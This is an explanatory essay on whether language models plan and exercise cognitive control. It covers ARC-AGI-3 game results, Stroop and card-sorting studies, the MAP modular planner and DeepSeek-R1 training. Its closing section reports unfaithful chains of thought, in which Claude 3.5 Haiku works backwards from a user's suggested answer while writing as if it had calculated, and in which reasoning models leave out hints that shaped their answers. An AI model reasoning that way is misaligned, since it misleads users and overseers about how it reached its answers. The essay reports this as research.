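ARC Prize published some of GPT-6 Astra's notes, which the model wrote in a shorthand it invented during play. One note records the turn, the player's coordinates, what direction the player is facing and whether it is carrying anything. Another matches each control to the spot on the grid that operates it. A third is a plan to extend one coloured arm to length 3, shorten another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1.

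These notes function as a map because they record where things are and what each action changes. They also contain sequences of actions that the model wrote down before carrying them out. As in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the map is at least partly in the text. But Kim and colleagues had to train their models to write maps in a fixed format, whereas GPT-6 Astra devised its own format for games it had not seen before.

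With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, because a program might solve a game but only after far more trial and error. But leading models tend either to fail to work out a game or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as people. Using fewer actions does not mean using less computation, and the run cost about 17,000 dollars.

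#### Writing the game as a program

Some teams did add outside help. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model plans by trying out moves in the program before making them in the game. This is a literal form of model-based choice, with the table of transitions written as code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, 38.3% with better memory and 95.4% with Schema. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% with Schema. Reruns raised both Schema results somewhat, because when a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score.

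In July, a model needed a lot of outside structure to do well. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did well using its own preserved reasoning. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that lets a model write and run code. There, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it saw.

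### How unfamiliar the games were

A model can skip the exploration if it has seen enough games of the same kind. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have been drawing on what it already knew. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

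A model's familiarity with common game mechanics doesn't invalidate its score, since people also bring experience of games to the test. But it makes a high score weaker evidence of the ability to map something wholly new. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that each has a fixed goal. Real buildings can change between visits, for example when someone locks a door that was open the day before.

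The near-perfect scores also do not show that models have overcome their poor results on pictures of rooms. The models in the study that used pictures were months older, and a coloured grid presented as text does not require a model to interpret a scene. Nobody appears to have published scores for the latest models on the camera task.

### Keeping to a goal for longer

Exploration takes time, and an agent has to remember its goal throughout. Researchers usually express the length of a task as the time a skilled person would need, because a model's speed is a poor guide to difficulty. The ARC-AGI-3 games are short by that measure, since the human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or about one every ten minutes.

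Real jobs last longer than the games and have vaguer goals. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two in the title lead its index of general ability and the six included the model that scored 100% on the games.

Neither failure nor success at these jobs is enough to show whether an agent has a cognitive map. An agent can fail because it loses track of the goal, but also because it lacks some knowledge or misjudges what the client wants. Many long tasks consist of familiar steps in a familiar order, so an agent with a good checklist can finish them without working out a new route, as the million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi showed.

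## What cognitive control is, and how language models do on its tests

Cognitive control is the ability to pursue a goal despite habit or distraction. Psychologists measure it with tasks so simple that almost anyone who keeps the instructions in mind can do them. The simplicity is meant to separate losing track of a goal from not knowing how to do the work, since either could make an agent abandon a long job. In 2023, the argument that language models lack cognitive control relied mostly on their planning errors. Researchers have since given the models these psychological tests.

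### A goal that tips the balance

The standard theory of cognitive control comes from Miller and Cohen's *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (2001). They propose that pathways in the brain compete, and that the one with the most support determines what a person does. Practice strengthens a pathway, so habits usually win. The prefrontal cortex can change the outcome by maintaining a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and how to reach it. This activity sends signals to other parts of the brain, adding support to the pathways the goal requires, so a weaker response can beat a habitual one.

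Their example is a traveller crossing a street in England. In most countries she would look left first, and the sight of the kerb still triggers that habit. A pattern that represents being in England supports looking right instead. If she is distracted and the pattern fades, she looks left again. After enough crossings, looking right becomes a habit too, and she no longer needs the prefrontal cortex for it.

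The best-known test of this ability is the Stroop task, which dates from 1935. A person sees the word RED printed in green and has to say "green". Adults have far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. According to LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, Cohen and colleagues reproduced the difference between reading words and naming colours in a 1990 computer model, just by training a network more on reading.

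Suppose, using invented numbers, that the printed word gives the answer "red" a support of 3 and the ink gives "green" a support of 1. Without a goal, the person reads the word. The goal of naming the ink adds 3 to the colour pathway, so "green" wins by 4 to 3. The margin is small, which is why people are slower on these conflicting, or incongruent, items and sometimes make mistakes. If the goal adds less than 2, the person goes back to reading. On congruent items, such as GREEN printed in green, both pathways support the same answer, so the goal hardly matters.

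The goal pattern only favours one pathway over another. It doesn't contain "red" or "green", so the same pattern works for every colour. It has to persist through distractions until the task is done, but a new pattern has to replace it when the task changes.

### Holding, suppressing and switching

Psychologists usually divide cognitive control into three abilities. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes them as correlated in people but separable. Working memory means holding information in mind and updating it. Inhibition means suppressing a habitual or distracting response. Cognitive flexibility means switching to a new rule when the old one stops working. A visitor to the six-room building uses working memory to keep track of the rooms she has seen, inhibition to walk past the door she normally takes, and flexibility when someone tells her to switch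 from collecting gold to collecting silver.

Control is different from planning. The visitor might work out that room 1 is now the better choice and then walk into room 2 out of habit. She would have planned well but lacked control. The Stroop task requires control but no planning, because naming a colour doesn't require predicting any consequences. Control also differs from general intelligence, since some patients with prefrontal damage keep their IQ scores but lose their jobs.

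Researchers have adapted four tests in particular for language models:

| Test | What a person does | Version for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of colour words | A picture of coloured words, or text that gives a word and a colour label |
| Flanker | Responds to the middle item in a row and ignores its neighbours | The row of letters or arrows as text |
| n-back | Watches a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter n places earlier | The letters as text |
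| Wisconsin card sorting | Sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to find the rule from feedback; the rule changes without warning | Pictures of the cards, or descriptions such as "two red triangles" |

In a 2-back test that ignores capitalization, for example, the third letter in G, V, g is a match because it repeats the letter two places earlier.

These adaptations change what the tests measure. Psychologists often rely on reaction times because healthy people make few errors. A model's speed isn't comparable with a person's, so researchers count its errors or look at the probability it gives to the right answer. A person doing the n-back test also has to remember letters that have disappeared, while the model usually still has them in its context window. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) points out that this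 removes the need to store information, but the model still has to select, update and act on it.

### Fifty digits but not one sorting rule

De Langis and colleagues tested six openly available language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion weights. They wrote thirty versions of each prompt so the results would not depend on one wording. The human figures are rough estimates from earlier studies.

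| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | about 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | about 0% |
| Remember items while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker, incongruent rows | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting, basic instructions | 12–32% | 77% |

The models were far better than people at repeating what they had read, which is easy for a transformer because self-attention can copy from the context window. But they had trouble even with reversing the digits, and they did worst on the tests of inhibition and flexibility. de Langis and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by control rather than memory.

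The lowest scores are about what guessing would produce. The flanker test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. In card sorting, picking one of the three rules at random for each card would be right about a third of the time, and none of the six models did better than that with the basic instructions. Adding a step-by-step strategy helped most of them, and the largest Qwen2 model scored highest, at 52%. A score at the level of guessing shows that a model could not do the task, but gives little indication of why.

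The prompts may explain at least part of the models' low scores. In three versions of the card-sorting prompt that de Langis and colleagues print, the example for the counting rule is wrong. It matches a card with two yellow triangles to one with four green triangles, which has the same shape but a different number, and gives the feedback "Correct". A careful reader would be confused about the rules. This can't explain all the low scores, because the prompt they print for the strategy condition has correct examples, and the models still scored well below people with that prompt.

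#### With a chain of thought

Written reasoning nearly removed the deficit on the flanker test. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason got 91% of the incongruent rows right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 64% to 98.5%. The chains of thought were hundreds of tokens long, even for congruent rows, where every letter calls for the same response.

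Reasoning helped much less with card sorting. With the basic instructions, the reasoning version of Llama scored 14%, against 31% for the ordinary one, and with the more helpful prompts the two were about equal. Qwen3-8B reached 53% with its best prompt. Many chains of thought reached the 30,000-token limit before finishing. In one of them, Qwen3-8B wrote that its last answer had been correct and then questioned whether the rule had changed. De Langis and colleagues present this as a failure to follow the strategy in the prompt. The prompt also included a warning that the rule could change at any time, so the doubt had some basis, but a player who acts on it after every correct answer can never stick to a rule.

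### Colour words in long lists

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Stroop task itself, which De Langis and colleagues did not use. The models saw pictures of one to forty coloured words. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five incongruent words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate with more words than GPT-4o did, but dropped to 24% with forty. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that people stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

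The failures are hard to attribute to poor image recognition, because both models could read the words and name the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly, according to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. They failed mainly when a meaningful word competed with the colour, and their error was to read the word instead. This is very close to what Miller and Cohen's theory predicts when a goal signal is too weak. When the list mixed congruent and incongruent words, accuracy on the incongruent ones fell almost to zero.

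In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. These models are all older than the ones that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games in late 2026.

Patel, Wang and Fan attribute the collapse to the transformer. Their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes transformer attention as "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Their results show a limit in several transformers, but they didn't test networks of another design for comparison, so they can't show that the design is the cause. Patel also told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and expected that more training data would let models handle longer lists. He regards such improvement as skill at one task, not general control. Miller and Cohen's theory supports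 that distinction, since the traveller who has crossed English streets for years looks to the right out of habit.

#### The same conflict as text

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models thirteen tests, including a text version of the Stroop task, and compared the results with published human data. All but three of the models answered without a chain of thought. On the Stroop task, the models averaged 93% accuracy on congruent items and 56% on incongruent ones, compared with 98% and 93% for people. The models gave the word itself as their answer on 38% of the incongruent items, while people did so on 4%.

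The average includes models with fewer than a billion weights, and size had a large effect. The gap between models and people was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion weights. The models also didn't do badly on every test of control. In a go/no-go test, which requires a response to one colour and none to any other, they wrongly responded on 25% of the occasions when they should have held back, compared with 21% for people, a difference within the margin of error. In this study's flanker test, which used arrows instead of letters, models and people also differed by no more than the margin of error in how many extra errors conflicting neighbours caused.

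On the 2-back test, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The most informative items are lures, letters that appeared recently but not two letters earlier. People said "match" to true matches 37 percentage points more often than to lures. For the models, the difference was only 5 points, so they seem to have detected that a letter had appeared recently without checking where. Only the three models that wrote a chain of thought separated matches from lures better than people do. Three models is a small sample, but writing out the steps should help with checking positions one by one.

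### Reasoning models sort cards well

Haznitrama and colleagues report much better results on card sorting. They tested ten recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly with their reasoning switched on. Their easy version had the usual three rules, and the hard version added background colour as a fourth. A rule changed once the player had sorted five cards in a row correctly. If a player needed g cards to get that far, the score for the rule was

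S = 5 / g

and the final score was the average over all the rules, with zero for any rule the player did not complete.

Even a perfect reasoner will usually score below 1. Someone who discovers a rule change only by making a mistake uses up one card, and may make a second mistake before finding which of the two other rules is right. They therefore need six or seven cards, for a score of 0.83 or 0.71. The eleven human participants averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could look back at their earlier moves, which is close to the best this strategy allows.

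On the text version, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. Models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range than on the study's other two tests. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already reported success on the same test. The low scores that de Langis and colleagues found therefore don't apply to transformers in general. But the newer models are also much larger, and Haznitrama and colleagues used different prompts and rules, so we can't attribute the difference to reasoning alone.

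Models did worse with pictures than with text, but people did not. The clearest example is a search game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not reopen a box without a reason. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. The description only repeated information already in the picture, so much of GPT-5's trouble must have come from extracting that information in a usable form.

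Repeated runs also sometimes gave very different results. On the hard picture version of the search game, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.24. On the easy version, it scored a perfect 1.00 in all three runs.

### Does written reasoning count as control?

Patel argues that a model avoids the test if it solves the Stroop task with a chain of thought or a computer program. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write a program that gets every colour right. He told Dolan that people can cheat in a similar way, for example by blurring their vision so they can't read the words, and that psychologists would then discard the result.

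The comparison works well for the program, which measures the colours without competition from the words, but less well for a chain of thought. When a model writes that only the middle letter matters, that sentence stays in its context window and influences every later token. In Miller and Cohen's terms, it is a lasting representation of the goal that favours the relevant information. People also repeat instructions to themselves when a task is hard. Momennejad and colleagues defined abilities by what a system does. By that definition, a reasoning model that passes the flanker test with a chain of thought has controlled its response.

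Patel's objection does hold when the network answers without writing out steps, as 51 of the 54 models in the study by Hou and colleagues did. A user who asks for an immediate answer may get the habitual one. The card-sorting results of the smaller reasoning models also show that a chain of thought can stray from the goal, just as an answer can.

### The comparison with frontal patients

De Langis and colleagues note that a person who sorted cards as badly as the models they tested would show signs of clinical impairment. A comparison with prefrontal damage seems natural, since neuropsychologists have used card sorting to study patients with such damage since the 1960s. But these patients make a characteristic kind of mistake, which psychologists call perseveration. Miller and Cohen describe how the patients learn the first rule without much difficulty and then fail to adapt when it changes.

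The models in the study by de Langis and colleagues did almost the opposite. With the basic instructions, only 2–9% of their answers were errors that followed the previous rule, compared with 12% for healthy adults, while 60–81% were other errors, compared with 9% for healthy adults. Random sorting would match the previous rule more than 2–9% of the time, so the researchers probably counted only some of these matches. Even so, the models could not keep following an old rule because they had never settled on one. Their accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, which suggests that they had difficulty keeping track of a long exchange.

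Weaker models in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues behaved a little more like the patients when they sorted pictures of cards. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. In some, the model drifted away from that rule, and in others it returned to one that feedback had already ruled out. The second kind of error resembles perseveration, but the study's measure counts a return to any eliminated rule, not just to the one that used to be correct.

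The Stroop results are a better match. Patients with frontal damage have trouble naming the colour when the word conflicts with it, and they do worst when the instructions change often. Many language models also give the word instead of the colour. This similarity shows only that a strong response beat a weak one. The patients' errors follow an injury to a known part of the brain, while a model's errors could result from too little training on naming colours, instructions that have little influence on the answer, or both.

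### Other reasons for failing or passing

A psychologist can assume that a healthy adult taking one of these tests sees the letters and understands the instructions, so a lapse of control is a reasonable explanation if the adult fails. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, so its failures may have other causes.

Language models receive text as tokens, which can each contain several letters. If a tokeniser combined the middle letter of BBCBB with its neighbour, the model would have no separate token for the letter it had to report. De Langis and colleagues checked and found that no two letters shared a token, so tokenisation doesn't explain their flanker results. In a text version of the Stroop task, the colour is also given as a word, such as the label "green". The model has to choose which of two words to report, and it isn't clear that reading one is more habitual than reading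 the other. Errors on this version may partly reflect confusion about which word the question refers to.

The wording of a prompt also affects results. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning and the old meaning interferes. On a scale based on the logarithm of the model's probabilities, interference was 3.15 when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule of a game and 1.75 when it presented it as part of a technical document. But interference appeared in about 80% of cases with either wording, so the wording affected how strong it was more than how often it occurred. Hou and colleagues also cite work by Hu and Lewis, who found that models can fail the n-back test because they misunderstand the task, not because their memory is limited.

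A model can also pass for the wrong reason, because it recognises the test. The Stroop and card-sorting tests appear in many textbooks. A model that recognises card sorting can predict before the first card that the rule will change without warning, which people are supposed to discover during the test. But recognition is not always enough. In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten incongruent words without instructions, identified the Stroop test, and still got three of the ten colours wrong.

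Psychologists have decades of evidence that these tests measure related abilities in people. Hou and colleagues looked for the same kind of evidence in their 54 models. They tried to predict a model's score on one test from its general level on the others and its average on tests of the same type, such as other tests of control. Grouping the tests by type predicted the scores no more reliably than grouping them at random. The comparison is limited because even in people, a test can produce a strong effect without measuring stable differences between individuals. But the result gives no reason to treat a low Stroop score as a sign of a general lack of control that will also show up in card sorting or planning.

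## Supplying the missing functions with separate modules or with training

Engineers can improve a language model's planning without knowing why it fails. They can write a program that has several copies of the model check one another's work, or train one model to check its own. Researchers have tried both, and the results are relevant to premise 4, which holds that engineers must add separate components.

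### What the 2020 proposal asked for

Russin (2023), in *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks*, reprints the 2020 workshop paper in which Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio argued that deep learning needs a prefrontal cortex. They listed four things neural networks did worse than people: reasoning over several steps, combining familiar elements in new ways, coping with changed environments, and planning in units longer than a single moment. A person who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Networks that had mastered Atari games often failed after slight changes to the rules or layout.

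For each ability, they cited evidence that people and animals depend on the prefrontal cortex. In one experiment, monkeys had to choose either the picture that matched the previous one or the picture that didn't, depending on the rule. Some prefrontal neurons responded to which rule applied, whatever the pictures showed.

Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio named several principles for an artificial prefrontal cortex but did not design one. A control system should influence many parts of the network at once, according to the current goal. It should have gates that determine when working memory keeps or replaces its contents. It should handle a few items at a time, so that each step can use the result of the one before. They also suggested that reinforcement learning may tune this serial process in the brain, so their proposal is compatible with training as well as with new components.

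In later chapters, Russin reports building one such principle into small networks by making them learn the structure of a command separately from its content. The networks then became much better at understanding new combinations. Qin and colleagues have since found a similar separation, between names and family roles, in ordinary language models that nobody designed to have it. Russin had allowed for this possibility, noting that researchers easily underestimate what large, generic networks can learn on their own.

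### Six jobs for one language model

Mondal and colleagues built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which divides planning into six jobs and gives each to a separate copy of GPT-4. Each copy has its own prompt and, in most tasks, two or three worked examples. The copies have identical weights, so they differ only in their input.

| Module | Job | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Sets a subgoal on the way to the goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
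| Actor | Proposes actions | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects illegal actions and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the situation after an action | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether a goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mondal and colleagues base these matches on similar functions and describe them as parallels, not as a simulation of the brain.

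An ordinary computer program passes text between the modules:

1. The task decomposer writes a subgoal.
2. The actor proposes two actions. If the monitor finds one illegal, the actor reads the explanation and tries again, up to ten times.
3. The predictor works out the situation that would follow each action.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 from each of these situations, which gives up to four possible futures, each two actions ahead.
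5. The evaluator estimates how far each future is from the subgoal, and the program selects the first action on the way to the best one.
6. The predicted situation becomes the new starting point. The loop continues until the orchestrator finds that the plan has reached the subgoal and then the final goal.

MAP outputs the plan only at the end, so it chooses every action by its predicted consequences before carrying any out. This is planning in the sense used here, with the predictor as the model of the environment.

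### One move of the Tower of Hanoi

To make the puzzle hard to recognise, Mondal and colleagues replaced the pegs with three lists and the disks with numbers, from 0 for the largest disk to 2 for the smallest. Only the last number in a list can move, and it cannot join a list that contains a larger number. At the start, list A holds 0, 1 and 2, and the goal is to move all three to list C.

The task decomposer sets a subgoal that leaves 0 in A and puts 1 and 2 in B, because 0 has to reach C first and the other two are in its way. If the actor proposes moving 1, the monitor should reject the move because 1 is not the last number in its list. The only legal moves are 2 to B and 2 to C.

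Suppose the search looks at these two futures:

- 2 goes to C, then 1 goes to B. One more move, 2 to B, completes the subgoal.
- 2 goes to B, then 1 goes to C. The subgoal is now three moves away, because 2 has to leave B, let 1 in and come back.

A correct evaluation favours the first future, so the program adds "move 2 from A to C" to the plan.

However, the evaluator can easily get this wrong. Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the formula for estimating distances. For each number, it adds the difference between its current and intended positions within a list, plus a penalty p if the number is in the wrong list. In the first future, only 2 is out of place. It has to move from first position in C to second position in B, which adds 1 + p. In the second future, 1 is in the wrong list, which adds p, and 2 is in the right list but one position too early, which adds 1. The total is again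 1 + p, so the formula gives the same estimate for a future one move from the subgoal as for one three moves away. When two futures tie, the program picks one at random.

The evaluator is a language model and may not apply the formula exactly, and it caused some of MAP's failures. In one run, MAP failed on six of 24 three-disk problems. The actor and the evaluator both made mistakes in all six, and the task decomposer made mistakes in two. The monitor, the predictor and the orchestrator made none.

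### How much MAP improved GPT-4

The table compares MAP with GPT-4 on its own. The middle column gives the better of two results with worked examples, one with intermediate steps and one without. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4 without examples | GPT-4 with examples | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
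| Four-step path, 15 rooms | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Path to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Detour | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Reward revaluation | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

MAP made no illegal moves on the Tower of Hanoi, even with four disks, though its examples covered only three. GPT-4 alone, given no examples, made illegal moves 30% of the time with three disks and 50% with four. The text of the MAP paper reports no invented doors in any of the room tasks, but its detailed results show 1% on detours.

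Removing one part of MAP at a time shows how much each contributed on the three-disk puzzle. MAP solved 50% of the problems without the task decomposer, 32% without the search and 27% without the monitor. Without the monitor, 31% of its moves were illegal, almost the same rate as for GPT-4 alone. In their talk, Easterbrook and Momennejad give 31% as the highest error rate of the other methods, but the figure matches MAP without the monitor.

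The monitor's contribution is the most informative, because the monitor is just another copy of GPT-4. GPT-4 could apply the rules when it only had to check a move, but often broke them when it had to produce a whole plan. This supports Mondal and colleagues' diagnosis that the model had the component skills but failed to coordinate them, and counts against the stronger reading of the 2023 results, that it lacked those skills.

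The task decomposer's prompt includes a strategy that psychologists sometimes teach to human participants, but the strategy does not fully explain the improvement. GPT-4 solved at most 50% of the three-disk problems when it received the same strategy without the modules. More computation does not fully explain the improvement either. Tree of Thoughts, another method in which a language model proposes steps and rates them, wrote about 7,500 tokens per problem and solved 6%, while a version of MAP that saved and reused earlier answers wrote about 2,800 tokens per problem and solved 77%.

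### Where MAP fell short

MAP and GPT-4 with examples did about equally well on reward revaluation, the task closest to the classic tests of planning. Their scores, 48% and 54%, differ by less than one problem out of 13. MAP never tried to use a nonexistent door in this task, so its errors came from choosing badly among legal moves after the rewards had changed, which the monitor can't prevent.

MAP also required much more computation. The original version needed about 149 calls to GPT-4 for one three-disk problem and wrote about 14,500 tokens, half of them from the monitor, while GPT-4 with examples needed one call and about 190 tokens. The researchers left out the search on Logistics and disguised Blocksworld because it would have required too much computation, so the low scores there come from a reduced version of MAP.

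MAP also depended on people for much of its organisation. The researchers wrote the prompts and examples for each task and decided which modules to use. They dropped the task decomposer for both the room tasks and disguised Blocksworld, and also dropped the predictor for the room tasks. MAP solved 27.4% of the disguised Blocksworld problems with worked examples and 8.2% without them. With examples from ordinary Blocksworld instead, it solved 12.2%, so some of their benefit carried over to the disguised version.

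An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, objects more broadly that engineers can't simply combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust goal-directed behaviour. MAP's results partly fit this warning, because its modules made plans legal much more reliably than they made them good.

None of the baselines was a reasoning model. The abstract of the *Nature Communications* version describes them as standard language-model methods and other agent systems. The MAP results therefore show that separate modules can help an ordinary chat model, but not whether they would help a model that has learned to check its own work.

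### Rewarding right answers

OpenAI described the habits that o1 acquired but disclosed little about how it trained the model. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a detailed report. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained language model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning.

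For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward, r, which adds a score for a right final result to a score for following the required format, with equal weight. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, ignoring the format score, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely.

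DeepSeek rewarded correct results, which can reinforce checking and backtracking without rewarding them directly. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a route, and both go through a door that doesn't exist. In the first, it continues to a wrong answer. In the second, it checks the list of doors, finds the mistake, returns to the last valid room and reaches the right answer. Only the second attempt earns the reward, so the words that began the check become more likely next time.

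DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and that it increasingly revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. The word "wait" became much more common at such points. On the AIME mathematics exam, accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on some examples of clear reasoning before reinforcement learning.

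Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen useful habits that a model already shows occasionally, rather than create them from nothing. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen model improved much more than a Llama model of similar size. Before the training, the Qwen model sometimes checked its results and backtracked, while the Llama model rarely did. When the researchers first trained the Llama model on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as the Qwen model. Examples with wrong final answers worked too, as long as they contained the right habits.

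### The same functions inside one chain of thought

Most of MAP's modules have a rough counterpart in what a reasoning model writes. Setting a subgoal corresponds to the task decomposer, and checking a step corresponds to the monitor. Writing out the new position of the disks is a prediction, comparing two options is an evaluation, and going back to an earlier choice is a simple form of search. Stopping to give an answer corresponds to the orchestrator's decision.

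The two approaches differ in when they check moves and what information the check uses. MAP's program sends every proposed move to the monitor, which otherwise receives only the rules, a few examples and the current position. A reasoning model checks a move only if it happens to write out a check, and its earlier mistakes remain in the context window, where they can influence the result. In Apple's tests, reasoning models still made illegal moves on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and a separate monitor might have caught many of them.

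A fixed loop has the opposite weakness, since it uses as much computation on an obvious move as on a difficult one. Training can teach a model to vary the amount, though not always well. The Qwen model, for example, kept rechecking a correct sorting rule until it ran out of space.

Training also uses an outside judge, the program that marks the answers. Unlike MAP's monitor, this program is absent when the model works on a new problem, so the model has to do some of the checking itself. DeepSeek achieved this with an ordinary transformer and no separate planning module, which counts directly against premise 4. Its approach fits the 2020 proposal better than MAP does in one respect, because Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio wanted control to develop through learning.

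### Which habits appear in the traces

Training on problems with checkable answers may not teach a model what to do when a problem has no clear answer. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, looked for differences in how models reason about these two kinds of problem, using more than 170,000 reasoning traces from 17 models. Most traces were chains of thought from openly available reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output.

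The researchers drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as verification, backtracking, setting goals and working backwards from them. A language model marked where each element appeared in a trace. The researchers also sorted the problems by how well defined they were. An algorithmic problem has a clear goal and a known method, a design problem has many acceptable solutions, and a dilemma may have no satisfactory one.

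On well-defined problems, each element appeared on average in about 37% of traces. On the least well-defined ones, the average fell to 28%, and the models relied mostly on putting steps in order, staying consistent and reasoning forwards from the given facts. Yet success on these problems was more closely associated with using a variety of elements, with the average strength of the association rising from 0.05 for well-defined problems to 0.22 for poorly defined ones (zero means no positive association). Kargupta and colleagues concluded that models use the widest range of methods on the problems that least require it.

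An association doesn't show that variety causes success, so the researchers also tried to change how the models reasoned. They identified sequences of elements that were common in successful traces and prompted models to follow them. For dilemmas, a model might assess what it knows, organise the considerations into a hierarchy, and then divide up the problem. The largest improvement on poorly defined problems was 60% according to the abstract and 66.7% according to the introduction, with no loss on well-defined ones. These gains suggest that the models had useful abilities they did not use unprompted, much as GPT-4 could check moves when MAP used it for that task.

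Scores on poorly defined problems warrant caution. A dilemma has no answer key, so a language model judged each response by comparing it with a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. An unusual but sensible answer might score badly. Trace length also matters because longer traces tend to contain more elements, and the researchers adjust their measures for this in a later revision.

The comparison with people also changed between versions. In the first, the researchers used 54 recordings of people thinking aloud and reported that people organised their thoughts in nested levels and monitored their progress more than models did. In the revision, which has 1,346 human recordings, people used fewer elements on poorly defined problems, just as models did.

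Finding a route through rooms is a well-defined task, the kind on which the models used the most varied methods, so the results don't contradict the improvements on planning tests. They are more relevant to tasks like planning a research project, where nobody can list all the legal moves and no program can grade the plan. Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's gives little direct practice with these tasks, which may be why the models used simpler methods on them, though the study did not test this.

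### Do the written steps produce the answer?

All the evidence from traces depends on what the models write, and a chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would fit.

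A reasoning model's chain of thought can also leave out important influences on its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

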